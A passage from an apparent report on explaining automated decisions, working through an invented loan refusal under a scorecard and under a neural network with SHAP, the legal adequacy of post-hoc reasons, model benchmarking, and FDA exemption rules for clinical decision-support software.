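It is uncertain whether Article 86 already applies. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that the right has no effect before December 2027.

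### One refused loan, two systems

Suppose the invented applicant from the scorecard example applies to two banks. The first uses the scorecard, which gives her 545 points, below the cut-off of 560. The second uses a neural network and refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 7.4%, the risk that corresponds to 560 points. The network estimates her risk at 12%.

The second bank explains the refusal with SHAP. It compares her with a reference applicant whose file is the same except for low credit use and no late payments. The network's predictions for the four possible combinations are:

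| | No late payment | One late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low credit use | 5% | 6% |
| High credit use | 6% | 12% |

Each problem adds one percentage point by itself and six when the other is present. SHAP averages the two figures and assigns each problem 3.5 points.

| | Scorecard | Network with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| High credit use | 26 points lost | 3.5 percentage points of risk |
| Late payment | 23 points lost | 3.5 percentage points of risk |
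| Age of oldest account | 10 points lost | 0 |
| Recent credit applications | 7 points lost | 0 |
| Result if her credit use were low | 571 points, accepted | 6% risk, accepted |
| Result without the late payment | 568 points, accepted | 6% risk, accepted |

The two US refusal letters could be almost identical. Both banks can list "share of credit limit in use" and "late payment" as reasons, because neither has to explain how or why these counted against her. The first bank might also list the other two factors.

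If she asks what would have got her the loan, the scorecard already shows that lower credit use would have been enough. The SHAP shares would lead her to expect lower credit use to reduce her risk from 12% to 8.5%, which is still too high, but it would actually reduce it to 6%. The second bank can find this out by running a copy of her record with lower credit use through the network. The CJEU suggested that this kind of information might be sufficient, and the bank can produce it without SHAP.

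The choice of reference applicant also affects the reasons given in the letter. If the second bank compares her with someone who uses just as much of their limit but has no late payments, SHAP assigns all six points of the difference to the late payment and none to credit use. Her letter would then omit a factor she could have changed to get the loan. A scorecard comparison can omit a factor in the same way, but anyone with the table would still see the 26 points available for low credit use.

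### Whether post-hoc reasons are enough

A lender that uses SHAP has a reasonable legal case. Regulation B requires the lender to name the factors behind its decision, and SHAP identifies them. The CJEU did not require companies to disclose the full algorithm. When it held that a complex model does not excuse a company from explaining its decisions, it assumed that companies would keep using such models. If legislators had wanted to ban models that need a separate explanation, they could have done so.

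The case against relying on post-hoc explanations is that the reasons given must be true of the model. Regulation B refers to the factors "actually considered or scored", and the CJEU to the principles "actually applied". A post-hoc method may misidentify them. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso note in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* that SHAP relies on approximations, and different tools often disagree about the same decision. A bank that sent out one of two conflicting explanations would need further evidence that it was right. The withdrawn 2022 circular contained a version of this argument, that lenders had to be able to validate post-hoc explanations and that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

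Under the present wording, a lender may use a post-hoc method but should be prepared to prove that its reasons are accurate, which a SHAP chart alone does not do. The lender could test each reason by changing that factor to an ordinary value, rerunning the model and seeing how the prediction changes. When no single change reverses the refusal, the lender has to test combinations, and the choice of principal reasons becomes less clear. A lender with a scorecard can get the same evidence by adding up points.

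### A complex model as a benchmark

A bank can also learn from a network without using it to decide applications. FICO did this with an ensemble of trees, which it used as a target for redesigning a scorecard. The method also works for a scorecard already in service.

Suppose a bank knows the outcomes of 10,000 past loans that its scorecard approved. A network trained on other records would have refused 500 of them. If 15% of those 500 borrowers defaulted, compared with 4% of the rest, the scorecard is missing some sign of risk. Analysts then look for what the 500 have in common. If many had recently taken out several small loans, the bank can add a row for small loans and test the new scorecard on fresh records. The comparison can't show which of the applicants refused by the scorecard would have repaid.

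In a related comparison on Lending Club loans, De Haro Rodríguez, Alonso and two colleagues trained two boosted-tree models, one without constraints and one with the direction of important effects fixed, so that higher income, for example, could not raise the predicted risk. The constrained model is easier to defend, though still too large to read by hand. Its predictive accuracy was lower only in the second decimal place, and both models relied on largely the same features. But it moved individual predictions towards the average, and it lowered the predicted risk of some eventual defaulters more than that of borrowers who repaid. A bank should therefore check both the overall accuracy and which applicants cross the cut-off.

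US bank supervisors accept benchmarking as a way to check a model. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Where a bank cannot easily evaluate a model's theory, it suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". It also advises banks to compare predictions with outcomes and to monitor models in use, including those bought from vendors who keep the code secret.

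The guidance treats complexity as a source of risk, which gives a bank some reason to prefer a simple model, but it includes no instruction to choose one. The guidance is also not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A bank can rely on the scorecard for its reasons for a refusal only if the network does not influence the decision. If loan officers look at the network's score and overrule the scorecard to refuse a loan, the bank also has to explain how the network's score contributed.

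### Medical software that escapes device rules

For medical software, the first issue under US law is whether it counts as a medical device. Since 2016, decision-support software has been exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
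3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026) and replaced that version on 29 January. The current text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is not binding, but the four conditions are part of the statute.

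For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language summary of the method, the data and the validation results, whether or not the software is complex or proprietary. It does not interpret the condition as requiring a readable model. The output should also give the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. CHADS₂, the stroke score with five yes-or-no questions, could easily meet this condition, and a network that uses the same facts might meet it with more documentation.

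Urgent software fails the fourth condition however simple it is, because the clinician has no time to review it. The FDA also expects over-reliance, which it calls automation bias, to increase under time pressure. In the FDA's examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device rules, but software that predicts a cardiac event within 24 hours cannot. By the same reasoning, a sepsis alarm would probably be a device even if it used a very simple formula.

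Software that analyzes images fails the first condition for the exemption, which depends only on the type of input. The FDA says it has regulated such software as a device for many years. A sparse BagNet that shows its evidence for retinal disease is therefore a device, just like the black-box ResNet-50. Software that works from a radiologist's written findings can still qualify for the exemption. For example, a simple formula that suggests follow-up options might be exempt if it used a radiologist's typed description of the edge of a breast mass, but a network that judged the edge from the mammogram would not be.

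Makers of non-exempt software generally have to satisfy the FDA before selling it, unless it is a low-risk type. They usually do so by showing, mainly with test results, that it is about as safe and effective as a device already on the market. The FDA does not review exempt scores this way, so their safety depends more on clinicians noticing bad advice, which they often failed to do in experiments.
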